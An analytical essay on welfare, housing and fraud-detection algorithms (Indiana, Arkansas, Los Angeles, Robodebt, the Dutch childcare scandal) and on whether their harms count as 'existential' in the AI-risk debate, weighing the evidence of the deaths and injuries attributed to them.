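# The documented cases of algorithmic harm cited as matters of life and death

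## What the cases are cited to prove

For about two decades, governments have used software to make or shape decisions about who receives public aid, who owes the state money and whom the police should suspect. A few of these automated decision systems are regularly cited in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Three come from Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018): an automated welfare system in Indiana, a ranking of homeless people in Los Angeles and a child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Critics of AI usually add four more cases: the formula Arkansas used to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes; Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients who often owed none; the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued parents for fraud;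 and the arrests of several Americans whom facial recognition had misidentified.

The critics cite these few cases to argue that AI already threatens the existence of people with little power, and that anyone who reserves the word "existential" for the end of humanity overlooks these people.

The argument took its present form in 2023. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn that AI might destroy humanity. On CNN he said that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalized people. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and another former Google employee, answered Hinton in a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She took his remark to mean "Those aren't existential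 to me", coming from a man whose wealth shields him from those harms.

Whittaker made the point more fully to Slate, in a passage reproduced in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argues that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people are at risk from these systems now, and that waiting for a danger that also reaches the most privileged person in the world means treating the threats to everyone else as if they did not matter until then. She says these people's "existence is threatened or otherwise shaped and harmed", which covers death but also many far less serious effects.

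Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, calls people harmed by AI systems the "excoded". An excerpt in The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) includes among them Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, all falsely arrested. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about superintelligent AI as a danger to the species, Buolamwini replied that the "x-risk" that concerned her was being excoded. She named autonomous weapons and the use of AI to "kill people slowly" through lack of health care, housing and economic opportunity. On a panel recorded in WIRED's *AI Horizons* (2023), she tied this to structural violence, the idea that social arrangements can injure people as surely as bombs and guns do. Her example was a lawsuit alleging that an inaccurate algorithm led the insurer UnitedHealthcare to cut short patients' hospital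 stays. She was still defending the phrase about slow killing in April 2026, according to the notes to the podcast *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System* (Bovell, 2026).

Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender cite similar harms but reject the word "existential". Their Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, opens with wrongful arrests and goes on to discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They write that these harms are the real threat, and that "existential risk" is a fearmongering term that draws regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Because Whittaker and Buolamwini apply the word to the harms present victims suffer, they have to show that lives are at stake, which Hanna and Bender do not.

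### Two senses of "existential"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly, using "terminal" for risks whose victims die or suffer irreversible ruin.

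| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | a thinning ozone layer | existential risk |

A recent scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, uses a later version of this definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise distinguishes individual and local harms from threats that humanity could never recover from. It notes more than 1,000 recorded incidents of individual and local harm.

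The critics' sense also fits in this grid. It covers the terminal column at the personal and local levels, where Bostrom puts death, permanent severe brain injury, a lifetime prison sentence and the destruction of a people. Bostrom did not call these harms minor, and wrote that even an endurable risk may be neither acceptable nor slight. But in the same paper he describes the worst wars and epidemics so far as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, which is close to the attitude Whittaker objects to.

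The most careful published reply to the critics is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues. They observe that Buolamwini's book moves between weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. They find the same imprecision on the other side, among researchers who use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition because his also counts a permanent loss of potential.

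They mainly dispute what they call the Distraction Argument, the charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm. They examine four supposed effects of such talk, which are more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, corporate attention to future risks, and laws aimed at future systems. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think, for instance, that a simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT prompted both the spending and the worry. On legislation, they note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They judge the charge largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs may exist. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI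 development, and the evidence is thin, consisting of a few laws and statements, search trends, and the continued funding of AI ethics organisations. Still, the paper is right to put the burden of proof on those who say that one concern has crowded out the other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the same charge in terms of finite talent, funding and attention, but takes no position on it.

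This reply only partly answers Whittaker's complaint. A government could attend to both kinds of danger and still require a higher death toll before acting on behalf of the poor. Some advocates openly rank the two. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

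That remark comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), the newest restatement of the critics' case. The paper answers the definitional point by arguing that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it, and that racism against Black people has been a catastrophe. In support, Silva and Oduro counted 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that only eight of the 2,182 they classed as AI safety research mention race. That number is low partly because of how they sorted the papers. They put each paper in a single class, defining ethics research by harms such as discrimination and safety research by misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, so a paper mainly about racial harm would nearly always be classed as ethics. The count therefore describes how researchers divide their work and cannot show whether anyone died.

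Other critics dispute the definition of existential risk. *Democratising Risk* argues that defining it by the loss of value ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told the WIRED panel that privileged white men had largely claimed the term, and suggested speaking instead of a "right to existence", which a single person can hold. She also argued that present deaths lie on the path to deaths on a larger scale. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops a version of this argument, in which smaller disruptions accumulate and weaken institutions until a shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. This account would connect the two camps, but Whittaker might not accept its terms, because it treats harm to a few people as existential only through its eventual effect on everyone.

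The two senses of "existential risk" differ, and no definition will settle which is correct. Under Bostrom's definition, a wrongful arrest or a lost benefit is not an existential risk, however cruel. The critics can make their moral point without the term, but they need the cases to show that these systems killed people or ruined them beyond repair.

### Eubanks and the "digital poorhouse"

Eubanks, a political scientist, supplied three of the cases and much of the language people use to discuss the rest. She argues that the new systems continue an old American practice. In the nineteenth century, counties sent paupers to poorhouses, and later "scientific charity" workers investigated the poor to decide who deserved help. Software now does similar work in what Eubanks calls a "digital poorhouse". She argues that it acts faster and on more people than the physical poorhouses did, that its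 complexity can hide what it does, and that it gives the nation the ethical distance to make choices it would otherwise find inhumane.

Eubanks visited all three places and based each account on interviews with people who lived under the system and staff who worked in it. Louise Russell-Prywata's *Book Review* (2018) praises the care of these portraits and notes that the book also draws on official figures, secondary research and the history of each programme. Eubanks sought out people the systems had hurt, and did not compare them statistically with similar people outside the systems. Such interviews can establish in detail what happened to a family and can expose a fault that an agency's figures conceal, but other evidence is needed to show how often the fault occurred and whether the older procedure did better. Russell-Prywata, who sympathises with the book, wonders whether readers with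 different politics would need more context to see that the problem went beyond a few tragic cases.

### Fixed rules, risk scores and face matching

The word "AI" covers three different kinds of software in these cases. The first is the fixed rule, a formula or procedure that people write and a computer applies, with nothing learned from data. Robodebt's rule was income averaging, which spreads a year's earnings evenly over its fortnights, whatever the person earned in each. Indiana's system and the Arkansas formula are also in this category. If a fixed rule does harm, someone can in principle read it and find the line that caused it.

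A risk score is a number calculated from data about a person to estimate how likely some outcome is, or to rank people by need. Allegheny County and the Dutch tax authority used scores to estimate a likelihood, and Los Angeles used one to rank people. The designers of these scores can seldom measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, which is something they can measure instead. For example, a county may want to know which children will come to harm but have records only of which children officials removed from home. A score fitted to those records will predict which children officials will remove.

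Face-matching software converts a photograph, often a still from a security camera, into a set of numbers that describes the face, compares them with those for faces in a database, and returns the closest candidates. Unless the operator sets a strict cut-off, it can return candidates even when the person in the photograph is not in the database. A false match pairs the photograph with the wrong person, as happened to Robert Williams, whose arrest Buolamwini recounted to President Biden.

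None of the cases involves a chatbot or a general-purpose model like those that companies such as OpenAI now sell. Scientific American's essay moves from wrongful arrests to a long attack on large language models without distinguishing the systems involved, although Hanna and Bender concede that "AI" is an ambiguous term. The cases can support their narrower warning about giving official authority to automated systems, for which a crude formula is as good an example as a sophisticated one.

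### Four questions for every case

Software never acts alone in these cases. A legislature sets a budget, an agency writes the policy, and an official signs the letter or asks for the warrant. Each case therefore requires separating what the software determined from what people or the law determined. According to the published summary of Eubanks's book, automated systems "rather than humans" now control who gets resources and who is investigated. Sometimes that is nearly true. In other cases, a program applied a harsh statute exactly as written, and scrapping the program would not have made the law less harsh.

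Assessing a case means asking how grave the harm was and who established it. A family knows what it lost and when, but rarely why the agency acted. A court can find that a rule or a notice broke the law, usually without deciding what happened to everyone affected. Public inquiries can often compel documents and testimony. A controlled study compares people under the system with similar people who were not, so it can estimate an average effect but cannot explain any single death. There is no simple ranking of these sources, and a case is strongest when several of them agree.

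The critics speak of marginalized groups, so it also matters whether a system singled out a group or the group was merely the one exposed to it. A score that adds points for foreign nationality singles people out. A score may also do this by using a proxy, a neutral-looking trait such as a postcode that tracks race or poverty. An error in a welfare program, by contrast, harms poor people because only poor people are in the program. The injury may be just as bad, but the accusation and the remedy are different.

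The last question is what would have happened to the same people without the system. Caseworkers lose documents and hold prejudices, and eyewitnesses identify the wrong person. A system may be bad but no worse than what it replaced, or it may rapidly repeat an error that a clerk would have caught.

In a hypothetical case, a state provides home nursing to 2,000 frail people, and a new formula reduces everyone's hours. An 81-year-old woman with heart failure loses two visits a week in March and dies in May. Her family blames the formula, and the timing is consistent with that, but people in her condition die every year. Among 2,000 similar patients, 110 died in the year before the cut and 120 in the year after it. Chance alone commonly moves such a count by about ten in either direction, so the figures are consistent with the formula having caused no deaths or twenty. They also can't show whether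 it caused this woman's death.

Her medical file might help the family show what caused her death. If a missed visit left a pressure sore untreated, and the sore turned septic, then the loss of care killed her. It would still be unclear how much the formula contributed. If the legislature had already cut the nursing budget by a fifth, a nurse deciding without the formula might have cut the same two visits.

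## Aid cut or withheld: Indiana, Arkansas and Los Angeles

Omega Young's case resembles that of the woman with heart failure. She had ovarian cancer when Indiana stopped her Medicaid in late 2008, and she died within months. Eubanks presents her as a victim of the automated welfare system the state had just introduced.

### Indiana: "failure to cooperate"

Governor Mitch Daniels had said Indiana had "America's worst welfare system", citing errors, fraud and poor service. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with a group of companies led by IBM to replace it. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), people who had previously dealt with caseworkers at their county welfare office could now apply online or through a call centre. Staff then scanned their documents into a paperless system, and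 the state decided eligibility centrally. Eubanks told NPR that the change replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers.

The software handled scheduling, filing and deadlines, and the trouble arose when a step went wrong. The Indiana Supreme Court's decision in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) describes the process. After an interview, the applicant received a form with ticks beside the kinds of proof required, such as identity or bank accounts. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties group behind the lawsuit, the state could ask for 20 to 30 documents and would reject an application if one was missing. When the deadline passed, the agency refused the application, or stopped the benefits of someone who was renewing, and posted a notice with a standard code. Code 315, for instance, meant "Failure to cooperate in verifying income". The notice did not name the missing document, so someone whose payslip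 a clerk had scanned and misfiled could get the same letter as someone who had sent nothing.

The court ruled in 2012 that these notices violated the constitutional right to due process, because people could not contest a reason the state had not given them. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary, *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the court also held that federal law allowed the state to refuse food stamps to applicants who failed to cooperate.

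Eubanks counts a million denials in the first three years, 54% more than in the previous three. Not all of the roughly 350,000 extra denials were mistakes. Unemployment in Indiana more than doubled after the pilot began, floods struck in 2008, and the state added a health insurance plan that drew far more applications than it had forecast. More applications lead to more denials even if clerks judge every one correctly. Measuring the damage would require knowing what share of applications the state denied before and after, and how many of the denials were wrong.

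The evidence that the system worked badly is stronger. In 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including wrongly categorised scans, long waits and letters that never arrived. The federal Medicaid agency reported complaints that Indiana was removing people from the programme inappropriately, and told the state it was breaking federal rules. The contract's penalties for inaccurate decisions were to apply only once the system was running in all 92 counties. It reached 59, so they never took effect. In December 2008, while Young was fighting to get her benefits back, Daniels called the project "far better than what preceded it".

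Young had received a letter that autumn telling her to recertify for Medicaid. She was in hospital and telephoned to say she could not keep the appointment. The state cut her off anyway for failure to cooperate. Eubanks says that she could no longer afford her medication or her rent, and that she lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009. She won her appeal the next day, and the state restored her benefits. New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* (2018) says she fought the decision "for a year", but the letter came only about six months before her death.

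Nobody has established that the loss of cover hastened Young's death. Eubanks described the sequence of events to NPR but cited no medical finding. The two Indiana lawsuits concerned the wording of notices and a broken contract, not deaths. Missed drugs and appointments plausibly shortened Young's life, but the timing alone cannot show that, and the same is true for the woman with heart failure. Young's appeal did establish that the state was wrong to cut her off. The automated system probably contributed to that mistake, because New America reports that her message never reached her electronic file, and a local caseworker who took the call might have moved the appointment.

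In late 2009 Indiana moved decisions back to local offices and ended its contract with IBM, and the two sued each other. A trial judge sided with IBM, but the Indiana Supreme Court held in 2016 that the company had materially breached the contract. In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), the court upheld damages of $128 million, less about $49.5 million in fees that the state owed IBM, which left a judgment of $78,178,109. Almost all the damages were for the state's cost of switching to a system with more local staff, and none went to the people it had turned away. One judge dissented, arguing that IBM had never agreed to supply that costlier system.

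The problem continued after IBM left. Indiana Public Media's *The human cost of fighting fraud, ending emergency Medicaid* (2026) reports that Medicaid enrolment fell by 343,000 in a year after the state began rechecking 1.8 million people in 2025. Many of those who lost cover may no longer have qualified. But one woman said she had gone to her local office daily with thousands of pages of documents, and the agency still let a patient's cover lapse for months because she had not "complied".

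### Arkansas: hours of care by formula

Arkansas's Medicaid programme paid attendants to help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as bathing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to set the weekly hours of help. After that, an assessor asked each person a fixed list of questions, and an algorithm used the answers to sort people into "resource utilization groups". Each group had a set number of hours, and a nurse who thought the number too low could no longer raise it.

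Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and cannot get out of bed alone, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that the new system gave her 32, nearly three and a half hours less a day, though her condition had not improved.

The figure usually quoted for Arkansas is an average cut of 43%. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* shows that this figure came from the plaintiffs in a state lawsuit and described their own hours of care. They sued because they had lost hours, so their average does not represent the whole programme, in which other people gained hours under the same formula. The state defended the change as fairer, because two nurses could give similar patients different amounts of care.

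But the litigation revealed that the software misapplied the formula, handling diabetes wrongly and miscoding cerebral palsy. According to Lecher, the cerebral palsy error produced wrong results for hundreds of people, usually by giving them too few hours. Unlike one nurse's misjudgement, a coding error can repeat for everyone in the state with the same diagnosis. None of the people affected could have found the error from a letter stating their new hours.

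In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. It agreed that the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that later payment could not remedy. They described going without food, staying in soiled clothes and missing the regular turning that protects immobile people from pressure sores. This is the best evidence of physical injury in the three cases, because a court weighed it and a higher court upheld the finding. The finding was still preliminary and concerned only a few people, and the litigation did not establish that anyone died.

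In May 2018, a county judge, Wendell Griffen, struck down the formula because the Department of Human Services had not given the public proper notice that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. His ruling did not depend on the formula's accuracy or on any injury it caused. When the department brought the system back under an emergency rule, Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that order in 2019.

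By then Arkansas had a new assessment system, which found about 30% of people ineligible. A person found ineligible loses all of the programme's care, whereas Dobbs had kept 32 hours under the old formula. In 2023 the state settled a suit by recipients for $460,000. The settlement did not decide who was at fault, but the sequence of events suggests that defeating one algorithm did little to change how much care the state was willing to pay for.

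### Los Angeles: a score for a place in the queue

Los Angeles County had far more homeless people than homes to offer, and it used a risk score to decide who came first. Nobody there lost a benefit they already had. Before such scores, American cities mostly housed people first come, first served, or in effect by lottery, according to Vox's *Homeless people in the US aren't getting the services they need* (2024). In 2012 the federal government began to require a standard assessment that put the most vulnerable people first. Los Angeles chose a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT).

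American Scientist's *High-Tech Homelessness* (2018), an excerpt from Eubanks's book, describes how the Los Angeles system worked. An outreach worker asked about drug use, mental health, sexual assault and other intimate matters, and the software added up a score from 0 to 17. People who scored 3 or less got no housing help. A score of 4 to 7 could lead to a short-term rent subsidy, and 8 or more to permanent housing with support services. When a flat fell vacant, a second algorithm searched for the person with the greatest need who met the building's conditions. That person then had about three weeks to collect a birth certificate, proof of income and other papers.

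By 2017 the county had surveyed 31,124 people and connected 9,627 of them with some kind of help. Eubanks could not find out how many of the 9,627 got a home, because the number includes people who may have received only a few hundred dollars towards a deposit. Among the people she followed, Monique Talley got an apartment, but Gary Boatwright took the survey three times and, Eubanks reports, never received any housing assistance.

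The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023), published jointly with the Los Angeles Times, analysed more than 130,000 of these surveys. White people reached the highest-priority group more often than Black or Latino people, and the gap between white and Black people appeared every year.

| Share placed in the highest-priority group, 2021 | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
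| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |
| 25 and older | 39% | 35% | 33% |

The score did not deduct points for race. Dennis Culhane, who studies homelessness at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to The Markup that Black people may be more reluctant to describe their dealings with doctors and the police. Disclosing those dealings earns points, so the score partly depends on how much people trust the person asking. Chantel Jones, a Black woman in a shelter on Skid Row, scored too low for housing and could not learn why, because case managers were instructed not to volunteer the score. A couple of years later she took the survey again with someone she trusted, said more about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. About a year after that she moved into a studio apartment.

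It is less clear whether the gap in scores led to a gap in housing. In 2018 the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, the agency that ran the system, found Black people slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes relative to their share of the homeless population, and Latino people slightly underrepresented. These figures may include people who found a home on their own, so they are inconclusive. Case managers also worked around the score. Some asked for exceptions, as one organisation did for a patient dying of cancer who had not been homeless long enough to score high. Others were notorious for giving everyone on their list a score of 17.

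More damagingly, the score hardly worked for anyone. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) and UCLA compared scores with records of who later went to jail, died or suffered another serious setback. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) quotes their conclusion that the tool was "not much more accurate than a random guess". The county's long and intrusive interview therefore predicted little better than the lottery-like system it had replaced.

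By then the agency had begun to give the score less weight. Under the Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), an adult generally needs a score of 8 to be considered, and after that priority depends largely on how long the person has been homeless or enrolled in a programme. Applicants must also have an identity card and proof of their social security number on file before a match, which was previously only preferred. This may fill empty flats faster, but it disadvantages people who lose their papers on the street. For adults, the 19-item Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool has now replaced the VI-SPDAT, according to Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026). The researchers expected a revised survey to reduce the racial bias substantially. Checking whether it has done so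 will require data on who gets housed, and the county is taking over the management of that data, as MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026) reported in October.

### Was the shortage to blame?

Eric Rice, one of the USC researchers, told The Markup that tools like these are "a function of a failed system" that lacks the resources to solve the problem. If there are ten homes for twenty people, ten stay outside however the county ranks them. At an event about Eubanks's book, the organiser Mariella Saba spoke of Barbara Brown, a 60-year-old woman who had died of exposure on a Skid Row pavement that January. Saba blamed the city for leaving buildings empty while people freeze, and did not mention a score.

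The objection is mostly right about Los Angeles. Suppose there are 100 homes for 1,000 people, 50 of whom will die within a year unless they are housed. A lottery would house about five of those 50, and a perfect ranking would house all of them. A score that predicts no better than chance would save about as many people as the lottery, so it would not add deaths compared with the old method. But the interviews were justified by the chance to save more people, and such a score wastes that chance. If it also favours white applicants, it shifts the risk of dying onto everyone else.

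Eubanks acknowledges the shortage, quoting the lawyer Gary Blasi, who calls homelessness "a carpentry problem" rather than a systems engineering one. But she argues that ranking people makes the shortage easier to tolerate, because it can leave comfortable residents with the impression that those truly in need are getting help and that anyone still on the street is unmanageable or criminal. She also objects that tens of thousands of people gave up intimate information and got nothing in return, while the police could obtain some of their personal details with an oral request. Her privacy objection holds however many homes the county builds. Her claim that ranking makes people tolerate the shortage is harder to support, and her own account contains some evidence against it. While the system was expanding, Los Angeles voters agreed to raise their sales and property taxes to house the homeless.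 They might have agreed to more without the system, but she offers no way to tell.

In Arkansas, a limited budget explains more of the harm than the software does, since officials chose how many hours each group would receive and could have chosen more. The budget does not explain the coding errors, which took hours from people entitled to them under the state's own formula. Scarcity is a poor excuse for Indiana, because everyone who qualifies for Medicaid and food stamps is entitled to them, and stopping Omega Young's benefits did not free a place for anyone else.

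## False debts: Australia and the Netherlands

Australia and the Netherlands demanded back money that people had already received and usually spent, so an official mistake could leave a household thousands in debt. The Indiana and Arkansas cases involved the withdrawal of help that people relied on.

### How averaging invented a debt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records that officials used showed annual earnings. Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used income averaging to estimate fortnightly earnings from the annual figure. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the Department of Human Services invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.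 Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 as undeclared income in each fortnight she was on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above the first A$100, it calculates that she was overpaid A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. Averaging also understates her pay in the months she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so no underpayment offsets the debt.

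Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry of the most powerful kind in Australia, found that officials had rarely used averaging before Robodebt, and then usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of steady pay. Robodebt applied it to people who did not reply or could not produce old payslips, and some debts went back to 2010. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, according to a government summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

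The same summary describes a 2014 departmental analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated figure. This gave officials good reason to distrust the method before the scheme began. Some of the differences may have been small, so the analysis does not show that 95% of people owed nothing.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people under Robodebt and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. About 254,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action received no money from the settlement. Officials had calculated the debts of about 202,000 of these people from payslips, bank statements or similar evidence rather than by averaging their income. The rest had averaged debts but had paid nothing towards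 them.

### What officials knew

The rule was so simple that government lawyers could see the problem early. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it. Human Services officials responded by removing references to averaging from their proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed".

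Staff ran the scheme manually for its first year, and the online system went live only in July 2016. Clerks applying the same rule could therefore do the same damage, though automation let the department send far more letters. In March 2017 a tribunal held that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, and it abandoned the practice only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejected it in September 2019.

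### The deaths

The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes a passage in which the commission also mentioned a third death, which "appears to have resulted" from a letter sent in 2017. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the inquiry was confident there had been others.

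Cauzzo died in January 2017, about ten weeks after a debt collection company began pursuing him for A$17,000. The New Daily (2023) reports that the debt later fell to zero. The department had known since September 2015 that he suffered from anxiety and depression and that he had reported suicidal thoughts. The Royal Commission found that staff should have put a warning about his vulnerability on his file.

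Madgwick was applying for unemployment benefit in 2019 when he learned of a debt of just under A$2,000. Riotact reported his mother's testimony that he was very distressed and believed the debt meant he would get no payments. She says in SBS News' *Anti-Corruption Commission says two people involved in Robodebt engaged in corrupt conduct* that he died within hours of receiving the notice.

Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, told a Senate inquiry in July 2020 that claims that Robodebt had caused suicides were "not correct", according to SBS News. The Royal Commission found that after Cauzzo's death, she and a deputy had been preoccupied with distancing the death from the online programme. It also found that she had known the Cabinet proposal was misleading and had stayed silent. She resigned from a later post at the Department of Defence in July 2023.

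Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had treated her son "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that the inquiry called the letter misleading. By July 2017 Tudge knew that two families had identified the scheme as a factor in a suicide, but he did not order a full review. He denied that he had been indifferent and said that the department investigated every suicide linked to its welfare agency, whose social workers handled about 5,000 referrals a year for people at risk.

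### The figure of 2,030

Social media posts often claim that Robodebt killed more than 2,000 people. McCutchan, in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, traces the number to an answer the department gave a senator. Between July 2016 and October 2018, the department sent 925,000 letters about income discrepancies, and 2,030 of the people who received one later died. The figure covers deaths from any cause, including cancer and car crashes, and the department did not record which deaths were suicides. The letters were not yet demands for money, and only 812 of the people who died had gone on to receive a debt notice.

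Jane Pirkis, who directs the Centre for Mental Health at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that about 6,500 people died by suicide in Australia over the same period. She thought it unlikely that Robodebt had caused almost a third of those deaths, though she did not doubt it had led to some. In August 2023 she knew of no statistical analysis of suicides caused by the scheme, and none appears to have followed.

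Researchers could do such a study by matching letters to death records and comparing people who received a letter early with similar people who received one later. If each letter went to a different person, about 100 recipients a year would die by suicide at the national rate even without a debt scheme, and the rate among people on benefits is probably higher. The study might detect 50 additional deaths a year, but it could not distinguish three from ordinary variation, as in the home-nursing example.

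### Can a debt letter cause a suicide?

The Royal Commission wrote of people who took their own lives "because of the despair the Scheme caused them". Suicide seldom has a single cause, and the phrase could mean either that they would have lived without the debts or that the debts contributed alongside other troubles. Testimony and documents can support the second claim, but the first is harder to establish, particularly for someone who was already ill. Suicide Prevention Australia claimed, more cautiously, that the scheme had worsened the risk factors for suicide.

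Cauzzo's earlier illness makes it harder to say how much the debt contributed to his death. It also makes the department's conduct worse, because officials knew of the illness and still let collectors pursue him. In Madgwick's case, the short time between the notice and his death, together with what he told his mother, strongly suggests that the notice was the trigger. An inquiry with access to official files examined these deaths, whereas nobody has made a comparable finding about Omega Young in Indiana. It is reasonable to conclude that Robodebt contributed to at least three suicides, though the full number is unknown.

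### Settlements and findings of corruption

In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of a government promise to cancel the averaged debts and refund what it had collected. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He also doubted that the government owed recipients a legal duty of care, which made claims for distress difficult to win.

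After the Royal Commission uncovered more about what officials knew, lawyers for the victims won a larger settlement. On 23 June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. Neither settlement included a finding on whether the scheme had caused anyone's death.

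In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services during work on the 2015 Cabinet submission. In 2017 Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The commission cleared four others of corruption, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Madgwick's mother objected that all the hearings had been private.

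### The Netherlands: the law and the fraud teams

In the Dutch case, the largest debts came from the tax authority's interpretation of a law. The state pays part of the cost of childcare in advance, and parents pay the rest. Under the tax authority's interpretation, parents who could not prove that they had paid their entire share were entitled to nothing. A father who received €12,000 but could prove he had paid only €700 of his own €1,000 share would have to repay the whole €12,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this interpretation for years, until October 2019. Officials could also refuse an affordable repayment plan to parents they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

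Fraud teams brought many families under this rule by investigating entire childcare agencies, assuming that a dishonest agency would have dishonest customers. In the Eindhoven case that brought the scandal to light, officials stopped the benefits of hundreds of one agency's clients before establishing that any of the parents had done wrong.

### The risk classification model

From 2013 to 2020 the tax authority also used a self-learning risk classification model. It learned from earlier applications which characteristics tended to accompany errors, gave new applications a risk score, and sent those with high scores to an official for manual review. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International found that the official was not told why an application had scored high. The official therefore had little basis for disagreeing with the score.

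One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a foreign nationality raised the score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory. Foreign nationals living lawfully in the country can qualify for the benefit, so the tax authority did not need to treat foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The tax authority had removed the indicator in October 2018, and the regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021. Officials also used nationality outside the model. For instance, after a report of fraud involving some Ghanaian nationals, they looked into applicants with Ghanaian nationality as a group.

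Low income also raised the score. The repayment rule burdened poorer families more, because the benefit is larger for people who earn less. When they lost all of it, they owed more and had less money to pay.

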